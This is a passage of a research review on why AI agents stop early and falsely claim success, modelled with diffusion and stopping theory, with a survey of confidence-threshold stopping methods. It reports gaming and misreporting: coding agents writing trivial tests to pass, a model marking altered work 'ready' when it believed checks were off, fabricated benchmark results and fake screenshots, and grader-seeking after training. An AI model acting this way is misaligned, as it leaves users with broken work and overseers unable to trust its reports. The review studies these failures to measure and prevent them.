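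How well an agent judges its own success probably also depends on the task. A research agent can check a candidate answer against each clue in the question, and having no candidate is a clear sign that its answer is a guess. But a patch can look complete and still fail because of a function the reviewer never opened. If wrong patches look as plausible as right ones, a patch's plausibility should hardly change the estimated chance that it works. By contrast, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) left the shopping and household tasks out of its main comparison because failures were so easy to see that simple self-assessment already worked very well.

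The two studies also used different models, so these explanations remain tentative. A direct test would take the same coding runs and compare the confidence of the agent that did the work with that of a reviewer who saw only the patch.

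## What makes agents stop early

An agent may report "done" too soon because it is too confident in its work or because it requires too little confidence before stopping. Li and colleagues suggest that both happen in long command-line tasks, where agents overestimate how much they have finished and do too little final checking. Early stopping has at least five possible causes, each corresponding to a different part of the diffusion and stopping models.

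| Possible cause | In the diffusion model | In stopping theory |
|---|---|---|
| Training made false claims cheap or extra steps expensive | A low boundary | A low cost for a false completion, or a high cost for a check |
| The agent expects to succeed | A starting point near "done" | An initial probability of success that is too high |
| Its checks reveal little | A low drift rate that the agent overestimates | A wrong likelihood ratio |
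| Its history is long or its budget is shrinking | A boundary that falls during the run | A deadline, or a rising cost of continuing |
| It stops out of habit or by default | No accumulation | No weighing of costs |

No published study appears to have fitted a diffusion model to agents' decisions to finish. The evidence comes mostly from related behavior, such as cheating on tests and giving up on puzzles.

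### A threshold lowered by training

Developers train most current agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In classic reinforcement learning, the environment usually determines when an attempt ends, for instance when a robot reaches its goal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model ends its own response by producing an end marker, so training also affects when it stops.

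A grader that misses bad work can lower the confidence at which an agent stops checking. In the earlier example, the penalties were 100 for a false completion, 20 for a repair and 2 for a check, and the agent should have kept checking until it was 95% sure. If the grader detects only 30% of false completions, the expected penalty for one falls from 100 to 30. An agent trained purely on that grader's score would score best by stopping at 60% confidence.

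In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu reports that coding agents in training reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and declared the task done as soon as those passed. They did not tamper with the scoring or rewrite the official tests. Fu found that forcing the agents to continue or giving them better training examples helped a lot, but that the problem tended to get worse in larger models. This is one practitioner's observation, without counts or a comparison group, and Fu says the cause is still unclear.

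An agent that stops early may have a strict confidence threshold but apply it to whether its work will pass a grader, not whether the work is right. It could be 95% sure that the work will pass a shallow grader and only 50% sure that it is right. Researchers who ask only for "the probability of success" wouldn't know which estimate they were getting.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, ran a controlled test of whether training makes models follow their grader. They took several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded a particular coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences.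 The preferences had to conflict because a model that follows its developer and one that follows its grader behave alike when the developer and grader want the same thing, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains.

The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies used the style. It tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. Some documents implied that graders reward secretly breaking a rule to finish a task, and others implied that graders reward admitting failure. The late version's honesty depended far more on which set it had read than the early version's did.

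This suggests that training could make a model more likely to falsely claim success when it believes graders will accept the claim. But the tests involved breaking promises and falsifying logs, and they did not measure when an agent stops.

An investigation supported by the MATS research program, *why do models task game*, studied behavior closer to the stopping decision. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart appear in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. It was supposed to mark its work ready if it succeeded and leave it as a draft if it didn't. The model had information that the automatic test of both requirements was switched off. In one run, it met the speed target by changing the chart's appearance but still marked the work ready.

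The researchers replayed this run many times from just before that decision. When they added a notice that the automatic test was back on, the false "ready" disappeared. A notice that the test was still off had little or no effect, so a mere reminder of the test does not explain the change. The expected penalty seems to have mattered here, although this kind of cheating occurred in only 2 of 77 complete runs.

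Training can also discourage extra steps by penalizing long responses. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) did this with agents that judge computer code. At first the penalty helped, because fewer runs timed out. But as the median response shrank further, from about 17,000 to 13,000 tokens, the average reward fell from 0.777 to 0.755. Over the whole period, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7. In *JustRL* (2025), a small reasoning model's score leveled off at 50% with a length penalty, compared with 55% without one. *ESTAR* (2026) directly rewards a model for stopping as early as it can while still giving the right answer.

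Training can therefore change when an agent stops, but none of these three studies counted false claims of completion. A low threshold for stopping also can't explain overconfidence like that of the web-research agents, because an agent that knowingly stops at 60% confidence should report 60% confidence.

### Expecting to succeed

An agent that starts out nearly sure of success needs little favorable evidence to reach the threshold for declaring it. This predicts that false claims of success come quickly and become rarer as strong evidence accumulates.

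The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected before coding work show how large the bias could be. On average, Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 99% chance of success, but it solved 22% of the tasks. On Wald's scale, 99% is 4.6 and 22% is −1.3. Wald's threshold for 95% certainty was 2.94, so an agent that started at 4.6 would have crossed it before running any tests. The other two models had a head start of about 1.5, equivalent to roughly three passes of the weak test from the earlier example.

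The agent made those forecasts before starting the task, when it had no reason to think the task was done. The bias would matter later, when the agent has a candidate solution and judges whether it is correct. The initial optimism may have faded by then, since confidence fell during the coding runs, though by similar amounts in successes and failures.

Stopping times alone may not show whether an agent stops early because it starts out biased toward success or because its threshold is low. In a diffusion model with a single boundary, raising the starting point by one unit has exactly the same effect on stopping times as lowering the boundary by one unit. Bontje and colleagues describe models of this kind that predict when a driver will brake, but not which of two responses the driver will choose. An agent that can only continue or claim success is similar to the driver in the braking models.

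Admissions of failure make it possible to tell a biased start from a low threshold. If the agent also has a threshold for giving up, a start biased toward success makes it claim success sooner and admit failure later, whereas lowering both thresholds makes it do both sooner. Stated confidence also helps distinguish them, because a biased start makes it too high and a low threshold by itself does not.

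Agents may also commit to an interpretation partway through a run. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 research questions about ten times each and compared its internal states across the runs. Runs varied less in length on questions where those states were more alike by the fourth step (a correlation of −0.35), which looks like the model settling on an interpretation early. But the similarity of the states had little to do with whether the answers were right. It averaged 0.90 on questions the model usually got right and 0.93 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer.

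Much of the similarity arose because the runs had read the same documents. Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects stability and can't show that an agent committed too soon. Compared with adding neutral text of the same length, telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs 28% less variable but no more accurate.

### Checks that reveal too little

Treating weak evidence as strong leads an agent to declare success falsely, and this can easily happen when it writes its own tests. Suppose half of all wrong fixes come from misreading the request, and the agent's tests catch every fault except a misreading. A right fix is then only twice as likely as a wrong one to pass all the tests, however many there are. An agent that began 50% sure its fix was right should therefore never be more than 67% sure. If it counted each pass as independent evidence, it would be over 95% sure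 after five tests.

Fu repeats an example from MONA, a Google DeepMind project. An agent writes a test checking that a function returns an empty list when given one, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The test is correct and the function passes it, but the function is useless.

An agent can also gather a lot of information that has no bearing on whether the task is done. In the everyday-app runs, Advani found that the call sequences most typical of false success were full of reading, such as repeatedly fetching payment history or liked songs, and the agent changed nothing before claiming success. Honest failures more often contained repeated attempts to do something, such as place an order. If the user wanted something changed, more reading won't complete the task. The tasks themselves may explain some of the pattern, though, because music tasks involve more reading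 than shopping tasks do.

An agent can also rely on its own reasoning instead of evidence. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success in customer service, it wrote an average of 1,274 characters of reasoning, compared with 486 for the other models. According to Advani, it reasoned that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

DeepSeek v4 Pro did something similar in another run of the chart task described in *why do models task game*. The computer was busy, so the timing test gave readings from 164 to 811 milliseconds, all above the limit of 150. The model measured one part of the job at 129 milliseconds, guessed 20 for the rest, and marked the work ready because the total of 149 was just under the limit. When the researchers deliberately made the timing test unreliable, false "ready" marks became more than ten times as common.

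Restoring the automatic test did not help in this case. DeepSeek marked the work ready in 73 of 96 replays without the notice (76%) and in 55 of 57 with it (96%). In its reasoning, it often planned to rely on the automatic test and try again if the work failed. That is not unreasonable, because although a later check raises the expected penalty for knowingly submitting bad work, it also reduces the harm from an honest mistake, so being sure matters less.

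Better evidence sometimes reduces false claims. When Chen and colleagues told agents in simulated houses whether their actions had been blocked, several of the agents made fewer false claims.

### A long history or a shrinking budget

If an agent requires less evidence to stop as a run goes on, it will accept evidence late in the run that it would have rejected earlier. Its later claims that the task is finished should be less confident and less often true, even if its tests are just as good.

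The DeepSeek run that ended with an altered chart fits this description. At steps 27 and 63, the model noticed that the automatic test wouldn't catch a change in appearance, and rejected the shortcut both times. It undid such changes twice, and at step 102 it threw away all its work and started over. At step 112 it wrote, "I've spent too much time on this", and took the shortcut, although it was no more legitimate than before. But this is a single run that the researchers picked because it ended in cheating.

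A larger study, *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), tested six models for "context anxiety", in which a model wrongly expects to run out of room. It used Tower of Hanoi puzzles needing from 7 to 4,095 moves, all well within the models' token limits. The study distinguished failures in which the model gave up and cited a lack of room from those in which it tried and got the answer wrong.

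| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up and blamed a lack of room |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4 Mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

In responses that expressed this worry, the models overestimated the tokens they had needed by about 24%, while in the others they underestimated by 19%. Training a model on correct solutions that showed no such worry cut the behavior by more than half, which suggests that it is a habit training can change and not a limit on ability. However, the models gave their estimates after finishing, so the figures don't show how many tokens they expected to need when they gave up. All six models also date from 2025.

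Newer models still seem to shorten their history before they need to. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) let models decide when to do this. A Kimi model told to consider it only at 85% of the budget typically first did it at about 84%. Without the instruction, it did so at 29%, and Claude Opus did so at 16%. One explanation is that developers train many models to keep their history short.

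Neither study is about false claims of success. The puzzle-solving models openly gave up, and a model that shortens its history keeps working. Shortening the history could still lead indirectly to a false claim of success if the summary leaves out a requirement.

Agents often have plenty of budget left when they stop early. In the patient cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash used less than a third of its allowed actions on average, and the seven agents that made the same "false finish" on one command-line task still had time left. A shrinking budget explains those stops only if the agents badly misjudged how much more time or how many more actions they would need.

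### Stopping without weighing evidence

Some stops may involve no judgement about the task. A run can end because the model omitted a tool call, and two of the agent designs in Advani's data always record "success" when they finish. A diffusion model fitted to those claims would still produce a threshold, but it wouldn't reflect any judgement by the agent.

A model may also have learned that certain events usually come just before a closing message. Fu cites a description of agents finishing at the first sign of progress, such as one passing test or an applied patch, regardless of what the full task requires. If this were the full explanation, when an agent stops would depend on how the run looks and not on the stakes or the quality of the tests.

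An even simpler version is that the agent has a fixed chance of stopping at each step. If that chance were 5%, half of all runs would end by step 14, whether or not the task was finished. The tests in simulated houses are evidence against this, because correct reports came on average less than two steps after the agent reached the goal. At least in the runs with correct reports, the agents must have been responding to something in the scene.

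The experiments in *why do models task game* also suggest that shortcuts depend on the situation rather than on a fixed habit. In one, DeepSeek had to set up an automatic check of every source file, but the files contained 258 existing errors it would have had to fix. It took a shortcut in 69 of 100 attempts. Shortcuts became less common when the prompt said the work would be reviewed, and they fell further when the reviewer was a senior engineer than when it was a simple pattern-matching script. In another task, the model cheated more when the score was all or nothing than when it could earn partial credit.

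The wording of the final report may be more automatic than the decision to stop. DeepSeek made up a benchmark result in 38 of 100 replays of the run with unreliable timings, and its reasoning showed no plan to mislead. In another task, it could not take a screenshot the user had asked for, and in 22 of 175 runs it supplied a fake one without saying so. Its reasoning before such reports was often just a remark that it would now summarize its work. The researchers suggest that training may have favored reports that sound successful. It is also possible that the model decided to mislead without writing this down.

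The same agent could sometimes stop because it decides to and sometimes because it lapses. *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) describes a diffusion model in which people switch between an engaged and a lapsed state, with a different drift rate in each. A similar model for agents could estimate how many stops are decisions and how many are lapses.

### How language models add up evidence

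Two recent experiments directly tested whether language models combine evidence as Wald's test requires. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models one letter at a time and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The ideal method is to keep a running total, like Wald's, adding 1 for one target and subtracting 1 for the other. Every letter should count equally, whether it comes early or late.

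When the models answered directly, they were about as accurate as guessing. The last few letters influenced their answers far more than the rest, most of which had very little effect. When the models could reason first, they did better and weighted the letters almost equally. In the examples the researchers inspected, the models went back through the letters and wrote out a count. Their reasoning grew much more with the number of letters than with how close the count was.

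The models seem to have counted the letters at the end instead of keeping a running total as they arrived. Xue and colleagues did not check the models' internal states for a hidden count, so they can't rule one out. The result suggests that when an agent reports without much reasoning, one recent passing test could outweigh several earlier failures.

In a second version of the task, the models played ten games in a row, answering directly and getting feedback after each game. They could answer early or wait for more letters. Over the ten games, their choices became more decisive, but they assigned less probability to the correct answer and relied even more on the latest letter. All seven models are fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters for each token, so larger models may behave differently.

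Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, also tested how models choose their evidence. A player sees four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time, while the others show it 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the 90% button. A perfect player would be right in 67.8% of games, and the human participants were right in about 61%.

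The researchers separated the success lost by pressing uninformative buttons from the success lost by misusing the results.

| | Lost by choosing presses badly | Lost by using the results badly |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from using results badly by 10.9 points on average, but it reduced their losses from choosing the wrong buttons to press by only 3.0. If the same holds for agents at work, they may interpret test results well but choose tests that reveal little. This is only weak evidence, because choosing between four buttons is much simpler than designing a software test.

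Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of each player's behavior, the closest published work to a diffusion model of agents. One of its parameters, β, describes how a player weights older and newer evidence. When β is positive, evidence from round u has a weight of exp(−β(t − u)) by round t, so old evidence fades. When β is 0, all evidence counts equally, and when β is negative, early evidence counts most. The best players had values near 0. In one example, the evidence first favored button C and then, around round 11, began to favor button A. gpt-oss-20b switched to A when it reasoned at length but stayed with C when it reasoned briefly.

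This fitted model has no threshold for stopping, because the experimenters fixed the number of presses. The models in the main letter-counting experiment also had to wait for the last letter. These studies show how models use evidence, but not how much they need before they stop.

### Testing the analogy on Advani's data

In the everyday-app runs, the number of calls an agent made before stopping is a rough substitute for decision time. On average, false claims of success came sooner than admissions of failure on easy tasks (23 calls against 37) and later on hard ones (51 against 34). People show a similar pattern, with errors that tend to be fast on easy tasks and slow on hard ones.

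It isn't a proper test, because false claims and admissions are different responses. In the simple diffusion model, the time taken to reach the "done" boundary has the same distribution whether the drift is toward that boundary or equally strong away from it, wherever the path starts. Times to two different boundaries match only if the path starts midway between them. A proper test would compare false claims of success with true ones, but Advani gives no call counts for the true ones.

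In the simple model, weaker evidence on hard tasks can't alone explain the reversal between easy and hard tasks, because paths reach the nearer boundary sooner on average whatever the drift. Either the start or a boundary changed with difficulty, or the runs within each level differed a great deal. The second explanation seems likely. Some hard tasks may have presented an obvious obstacle that led to a quick admission, while others kept the agent searching until it claimed something. The averages also combine four models and two agent designs.

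### Objections to the analogy

The number of calls an agent makes mostly measures how much work it does. In the dot experiments, people spent nearly all of each trial looking at the evidence and deciding. A diffusion model counts everything else, such as moving a finger to a key, as a short "non-decision time". For an agent writing software, almost the whole run is non-decision time, and a few test runs near the end may be the only part that resembles accumulating evidence.

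Agents may also not accumulate evidence at all. A person watching dots carries a running impression from one moment to the next, but an agent's record of its progress is mainly the text in its prompt, which it can reread and reinterpret at every step. It can abandon a conclusion suddenly, as the web-research agents did when they switched to a new line of search. Summarizing the history can also delete evidence, which has no equivalent in the diffusion model.

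The agent also changes what it is judging and chooses which evidence to collect. Quickest detection deals with part of this problem, but the basic diffusion model does not. A flexible enough model can also fit almost any pattern of stopping times. If researchers allow the boundary to fall, the drift to vary and the agent to lapse, they could learn little from a good fit about which of these is happening.

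Even if no diffusing quantity exists inside an agent, the parameters are still useful as questions about whether it expected too much, misread its evidence or demanded too little of it. Agents are also easier to study than people in one respect. Researchers can copy a run at any point and replay it hundreds of times with one sentence changed, whereas the medical students in the reading-time study could diagnose each case only once.

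### An experiment to separate the causes

The cleanest experiment would have the agent judge finished software instead of writing it. Researchers would collect programs, half of them right and half wrong according to a hidden test. The agent could read the request and run tests but not edit anything, and would have to report "done" or "not done". Each program's correctness would then stay fixed, as the diffusion model requires, and the number of tests the agent ran would measure how much evidence it needed before deciding.

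Three features would vary independently:

- **Stakes.** The prompt says either that a wrong "done" goes into a draft that is easy to correct, or that it immediately sends wrong bills to customers.
- **Quality of checks.** The available tests each pass either 5% or 60% of wrong programs. Both sets pass 95% of right ones and look equally thorough. The researchers measure these rates beforehand, choose tests that miss different faults, and tell the agent the rates in half of the runs.
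- **Budget.** The agent has either 20 or 200 calls left.

Three features with two settings each make eight combinations, so running each of 100 programs ten times per combination would take 8,000 short runs. After every test, the experimenter would ask a separate copy of the agent for the probability that the program is right, so that the question couldn't influence the original run.

The theory makes numerical predictions that can be compared with the results. An agent that starts out 50% sure a program is correct and wants to be 95% sure should accept it after it passes one strict test or seven weak ones. The agent should also test more when the stakes are higher. In the earlier example, where each check found half of the remaining faults, raising the penalty for a false completion from 100 to 1,000 would increase the number of clean checks needed from four to eight.

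| Cause | Higher stakes | Weak tests instead of strict ones | Smaller budget | Confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | More tests | More tests | Little change | Low but accurate |
| Expecting success | More tests | More tests, but too few | Little change | Too high, mostly after few tests |
| Overrating weak checks | More tests | Same number of tests, more false reports | Little change | Too high with weak tests |
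| Budget pressure | More tests | More tests | Earlier reports | Lower when the budget is small |
| Habit or default | No change | Same number of tests, more false reports | No change | Unrelated to test results |

Some additions would separate causes that look alike in the table. Telling the agent that 30% or 80% of similar programs were right would change its initial estimate that its own program is right, without changing the tests. Adding irrelevant text to the history while keeping the budget the same would show whether length itself matters. The researchers should also vary who will review the report separately from how much harm a mistake would do. An agent whose training taught it to satisfy graders should respond to a stricter reviewer, but perhaps not to greater harm that nobody would trace back to it.

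The main danger is that the agent recognizes the situation as a test. It might then ignore the invented customers, or take extra care because it expects a grader. We could detect only some of this by reading the agent's reasoning, so the prompts would have to look like ordinary work.

A second stage would let the agent edit the programs while keeping the same tests and stakes. If an agent judged programs well when it couldn't edit them but made many more false claims about programs it had edited, the problem would lie in how it handles its own changes. It might, for example, be relying on test results from before its last edit, or writing new tests based on its own misreading of the request.

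## Stopping at a confidence threshold

A confidence threshold set by the developer might keep an agent from declaring success too early, whether the agent is overconfident or willing to stop at low confidence. The developer turns a signal from the run into a probability that the task is done, adjusts that probability using past runs, and lets the agent finish only when it is above the threshold. But so far, researchers have mostly used such thresholds to stop models that would otherwise continue too long.

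### From a signal to a decision

The developer has to decide what the probability refers to. The small model that Hathidara trained predicted whether its run would eventually succeed, but an agent deciding whether to finish needs the probability that the work is already right. Halfway through a promising run, eventual success might be 80% likely even though the work would certainly fail if the agent submitted it then.

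Whichever confidence signal the developer chooses, the raw scores are usually too high, so the developer recalibrates them on past runs with known outcomes. A common method is Platt scaling, which *EarlyEval* (2026) uses to end benchmark runs once their outcome looks clear:

p = σ(a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b)

Here s is the raw score, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and p is the adjusted probability. The developer picks the values of a and b that best match the known outcomes. If a is 0.5 and b is −1, a stated confidence of 60% becomes 31%, and 95% becomes 62%. The agent would have to state 99.8% to reach an adjusted 90%.

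Stated confidence may be too coarse for fine distinctions. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that when a model stated its confidence in words, changing the target accuracy on math problems made the actual accuracy change in steps rather than smoothly.

The threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies Chow's rule, a standard way to choose between answering and withholding an answer, to agents that query medical databases. In the simplest case, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and a withheld one earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile if p is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 90% when λ is 9. If the agent can run another check, the threshold also depends on what that check would find, as in the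 earlier example.

The harness probably has to enforce the threshold. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that correctly judged a source to be useless but kept querying it. Showing the smaller models a running count of these judgements did not make them stop. When the harness enforced the stop, average success rose by about 3 to 10 percentage points for four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

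### What a statistical guarantee promises

Platt scaling gives only a best estimate, while conformal risk control provides a guarantee about the error rate without assuming any particular distribution of scores. In an example from *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a model attempts each problem once and then submits or withholds its answer.

The developer has 300 past problems with known outcomes and wants at most 6.5% of problems to end in a wrong submission. A new problem brings the total to 301, and 6.5% of 301, rounded down, is 19. The developer ranks the past wrong answers by confidence and sets the threshold at the confidence of the 19th. The model submits only answers above the threshold, so at most 18 of the past wrong answers would have been submitted. A wrong answer to the new problem is therefore submitted only if it is among the 19 most confident wrong answers across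 all 301 problems. The new problem is equally likely to take any place among the 301, so the chance of this is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

That 6.3% is a share of all problems, not of submissions. If the model submits an answer to only 20% of problems, almost a third of its submissions could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tries to limit errors among the submissions instead, which would be more useful to the user.

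The guarantee is also an average over the sets of past problems the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) explains that a related method, Learn-then-Test, picks a threshold that keeps the error rate below the target with a stated level of confidence. For a threshold fixed in advance, 59 past submissions without an error are enough to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of submissions at that threshold are wrong. If one past submission was wrong, the developer needs 93 in total.

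Learn-then-Test also suits stopping decisions better because it remains valid even if a stricter threshold sometimes increases the loss. Conformal risk control, as formally stated in *CARE* (2026), requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. This condition holds when the work is finished and the only choice is whether to submit it. But a stricter threshold for stopping makes a model work longer, and the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that a stricter threshold sometimes increased the error rate for many of its models and datasets, and used Learn-then-Test instead.

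Both methods assume that new tasks are exchangeable with past ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. A new model, a new kind of customer or a changed prompt can make this assumption false.

### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose 35% of an agent's runs succeed and its confidence signal can't distinguish them from the failures. A perfectly calibrated agent would report 35% every time, so it would never stop with a threshold of 90% and would always stop with a threshold of 30%. Platt scaling can't help, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

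A conformal guarantee can't help either. To keep wrong submissions at 6.5% of all tasks, this agent could submit only a random 10% of its work. Out of every 1,000 tasks, it would submit 65 failures and 35 successes. The guarantee would hold, but the agent would withhold 315 of its 350 successes. A signal that ranked every success above every failure would let it submit all 350.

Even a fairly good signal may never reach the threshold. For example, a signal might sort runs into two equal groups with success rates of 60% and 10%. Its AUROC would be 0.77, but a calibrated agent would never report more than 60% confidence. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) reports a similar result for a predictor that monitors agents as they work. On a set of command-line tasks, with the threshold at 95%, the predictor never stopped a GPT-5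 mini run as a success.

A threshold therefore needs a second rule for runs that never reach it. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds a lower threshold that rises as a model reasons. If the model's confidence doesn't grow fast enough to stay above it, the model stops and the problem counts as unsolvable within the budget. The paper sets both thresholds from target error rates, using problems with known answers. An agent stopped by the lower threshold should report that it failed.

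### Sampling repeated answers

If a model answers the same question several times, the most common answer is often more accurate than a single attempt. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) presents a method for deciding how many attempts are needed. After each attempt, the method calculates the probability that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often in the long run, and it stops when that probability passes a chosen threshold.

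When there are only two possible answers, stopping at a confidence threshold is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. For 95% confidence, sampling stops once one answer leads the other by ln(0.95 / 0.05) / ln(p / (1 − p)) samples, rounded up, where p is how often the more common answer appears. If p is 70%, the required lead is four samples.

With more answers, the calculation depends on how spread out the model's answers usually are, which the method estimates from earlier questions. An exact calculation quickly becomes too slow, so Huang and colleagues track only the counts for the top answer, the runner-up and all the others combined. In a simulation with eight answers, this approximation needed 12.4 samples on average to reach 95% confidence, compared with 12.1 for the exact method and 24.6 for a standard rule that ignores past questions. With a 70% target, the standard rule stopped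 after a single sample and found the most common answer only 50% of the time.

The method looks for the answer a model gives most often, which may be wrong. On one set of common-sense questions, it identified Qwen-2.5-72B's most common answer 99.5% of the time, but only 88% of the answers it returned were correct. If an agent consistently misreads a request, repeated sampling will increase its confidence in the wrong answer.

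### Gathering enough information

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, train a model to recognize when it has enough information to answer. Their main test uses simulated conversations in which one model questions a patient and another makes the diagnosis. The training data comes from pairs of nearly identical conversations:

1. The researchers find a question whose answer raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. They label that moment "terminate".
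2. They replace that last question with another one, so that the chance of a correct diagnosis falls below 30%. They label this version "continue".
3. GPT-4o writes a reason for each label, and a small model learns from the conversations, reasons and labels.

The pairs matter because a model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said. After training on pairs, the model's tendency to stop rose sharply when the decisive information arrived. The full method diagnosed more patients correctly than stopping after a fixed number of questions, though its advantage was smaller on skin diseases, which were not in its training data.

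The trained model still made many mistakes. On 102 conversations, half with enough information and half without, the untrained model made the right choice 57% of the time. Training on pairs raised this to 85%, but adding the written reasons lowered it to 66%. Liu and colleagues also had the model state its confidence and stop at 80%. The confidence scores helped simpler versions of the method slightly but did not significantly improve the full method.

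*CASE* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies stopping theory more directly, to agents that search long videos for the answer to a multiple-choice question. Before each new search, CASE estimates the difference between the loss from answering now and the lowest loss from stopping later, counting both wrong answers and computation. This is the comparison in the Bellman recursion. The estimate uses 18 features, including the current support for each answer, the type of tool in use and the computation spent so far. A simple regression, fitted to complete runs, combines them.

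Across 18 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, CASE used 54.6% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points. The accuracy gain seems to come from making the model choose from the listed options when it stops. When the original agents ended with the same step, they were 1.9 points more accurate than CASE. So CASE did stop too soon in some cases, though the loss in accuracy was small relative to the tokens saved.

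Plain confidence thresholds did much worse. In 15 of the 18 combinations, no other method beat CASE on both accuracy and savings. The same was true of always stopping at the same fixed point in 11 combinations, and of a confidence threshold in only 2. Du and colleagues explain that confidence describes how sure the model is now, not how much another search would help.

### Cutting reasoning short

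Many models write out long reasoning before each action. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) introduces StreamStop, which shortens that reasoning without ending the task. A small separate model reads the reasoning every 16 tokens and decides whether the agent should act now. During training, it receives a reward of 1 if acting now would produce the same action as the full reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The reward is multiplied by a factor γ for every further 16 tokens. With γ at 0.99, waiting another 16 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a match by about 1%, for instance from 80% to 80.8%.

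In a simulated online shop, StreamStop cut the reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B by 42%, and the success rate fell from 43.0% to 42.8%. Success fell much further when fixed limits stopped reasoning too soon. It dropped to 35% when a limit cut reasoning by about three-quarters, and to 13% with no reasoning at all.

StreamStop's target is agreement with the full reasoning, which can be wrong. If the full reasoning would have led an agent to declare success falsely, StreamStop is still rewarded for helping the agent make that false declaration sooner.

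BELT, from Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, does aim for correct answers. The researchers interrupt recorded reasoning at regular intervals, make the model answer and grade the result. They then train a probe of the model's internal states to predict four things:

- **Now:** whether the current answer is correct.
- **End:** whether the answer will be correct if the model finishes its reasoning.
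- **Later:** whether a correct answer will be available at any later point.
- **Same:** whether the current answer matches the one the model would finish with.

A simple rule combines these predictions with a penalty per token. At a penalty of 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 1 percentage point.

These predictions show why a stopping rule needs more than confidence in the current answer. A model with 80% confidence may need to stop because further reasoning sometimes overturns a correct answer. At 30% confidence, it should continue if a correct answer is likely later, but stop if more reasoning probably won't help. BELT can therefore stop when the current answer is probably wrong, so an agent that used it would need a separate rule for what to report.

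On five sets of math problems outside its training data, BELT cut token use by 41% for one model and 51% for another without lowering accuracy. The same math-trained probe also shortened an agent's reasoning in two text games. In one, it cut tokens by 85% with no loss of score. In the other, where reasoning mattered far more, the best version cut tokens by 20% with no loss of score, but the uncertainty was almost as large as the reduction.

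### Ending runs that look doomed

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) ends the whole task if success looks too unlikely after a chosen step. A classifier estimates the chance of success from the ten least likely tokens in each step, the length of the output and how much the agent repeats itself. The method is meant to save energy when agents run on laptops, where a failed coding run used about twice as much energy as a successful one.

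With a 30-billion-parameter model, AgentStop cut wasted energy by 15–20% while losing less than 5% of the successes. Its classifier had an AUROC of only 0.6 to 0.7, but that was enough to save energy on coding tasks because 81% of the runs failed. With a much smaller model, the classifier was no better than chance.

*StopLoss* (2026) sets its threshold according to how many successes the developer is willing to lose. It records the highest failure score that each past successful run reached. With 90 such runs and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold goes just above the fifth-highest score, so it would have stopped at most four of the runs.

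Ending doomed runs could also prevent some false successes, because the harness stops the agent before it can claim to be done. Pham and colleagues did not measure this. A classifier based on token probabilities also seems most likely to miss the failures in which their agents were confident.

### How much this shows about stopping too soon

Most of these methods can't make an agent work past the point where it would have stopped on its own. They were developed by recording complete runs and looking for earlier points to stop. If the agent stopped too soon in a recorded run, the recording doesn't show what would have happened had it continued.

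| Method | What it stops | Target | Can it delay the model's own stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampling | Repeated answers | The model's most common answer, with fewer samples | Yes, by asking for another sample |
| CaRT | Questions to a patient, or reasoning | Correct answers without wasted steps | Yes, in the medical test |
| CASE | Video searches | Correct answers at lower cost | No |
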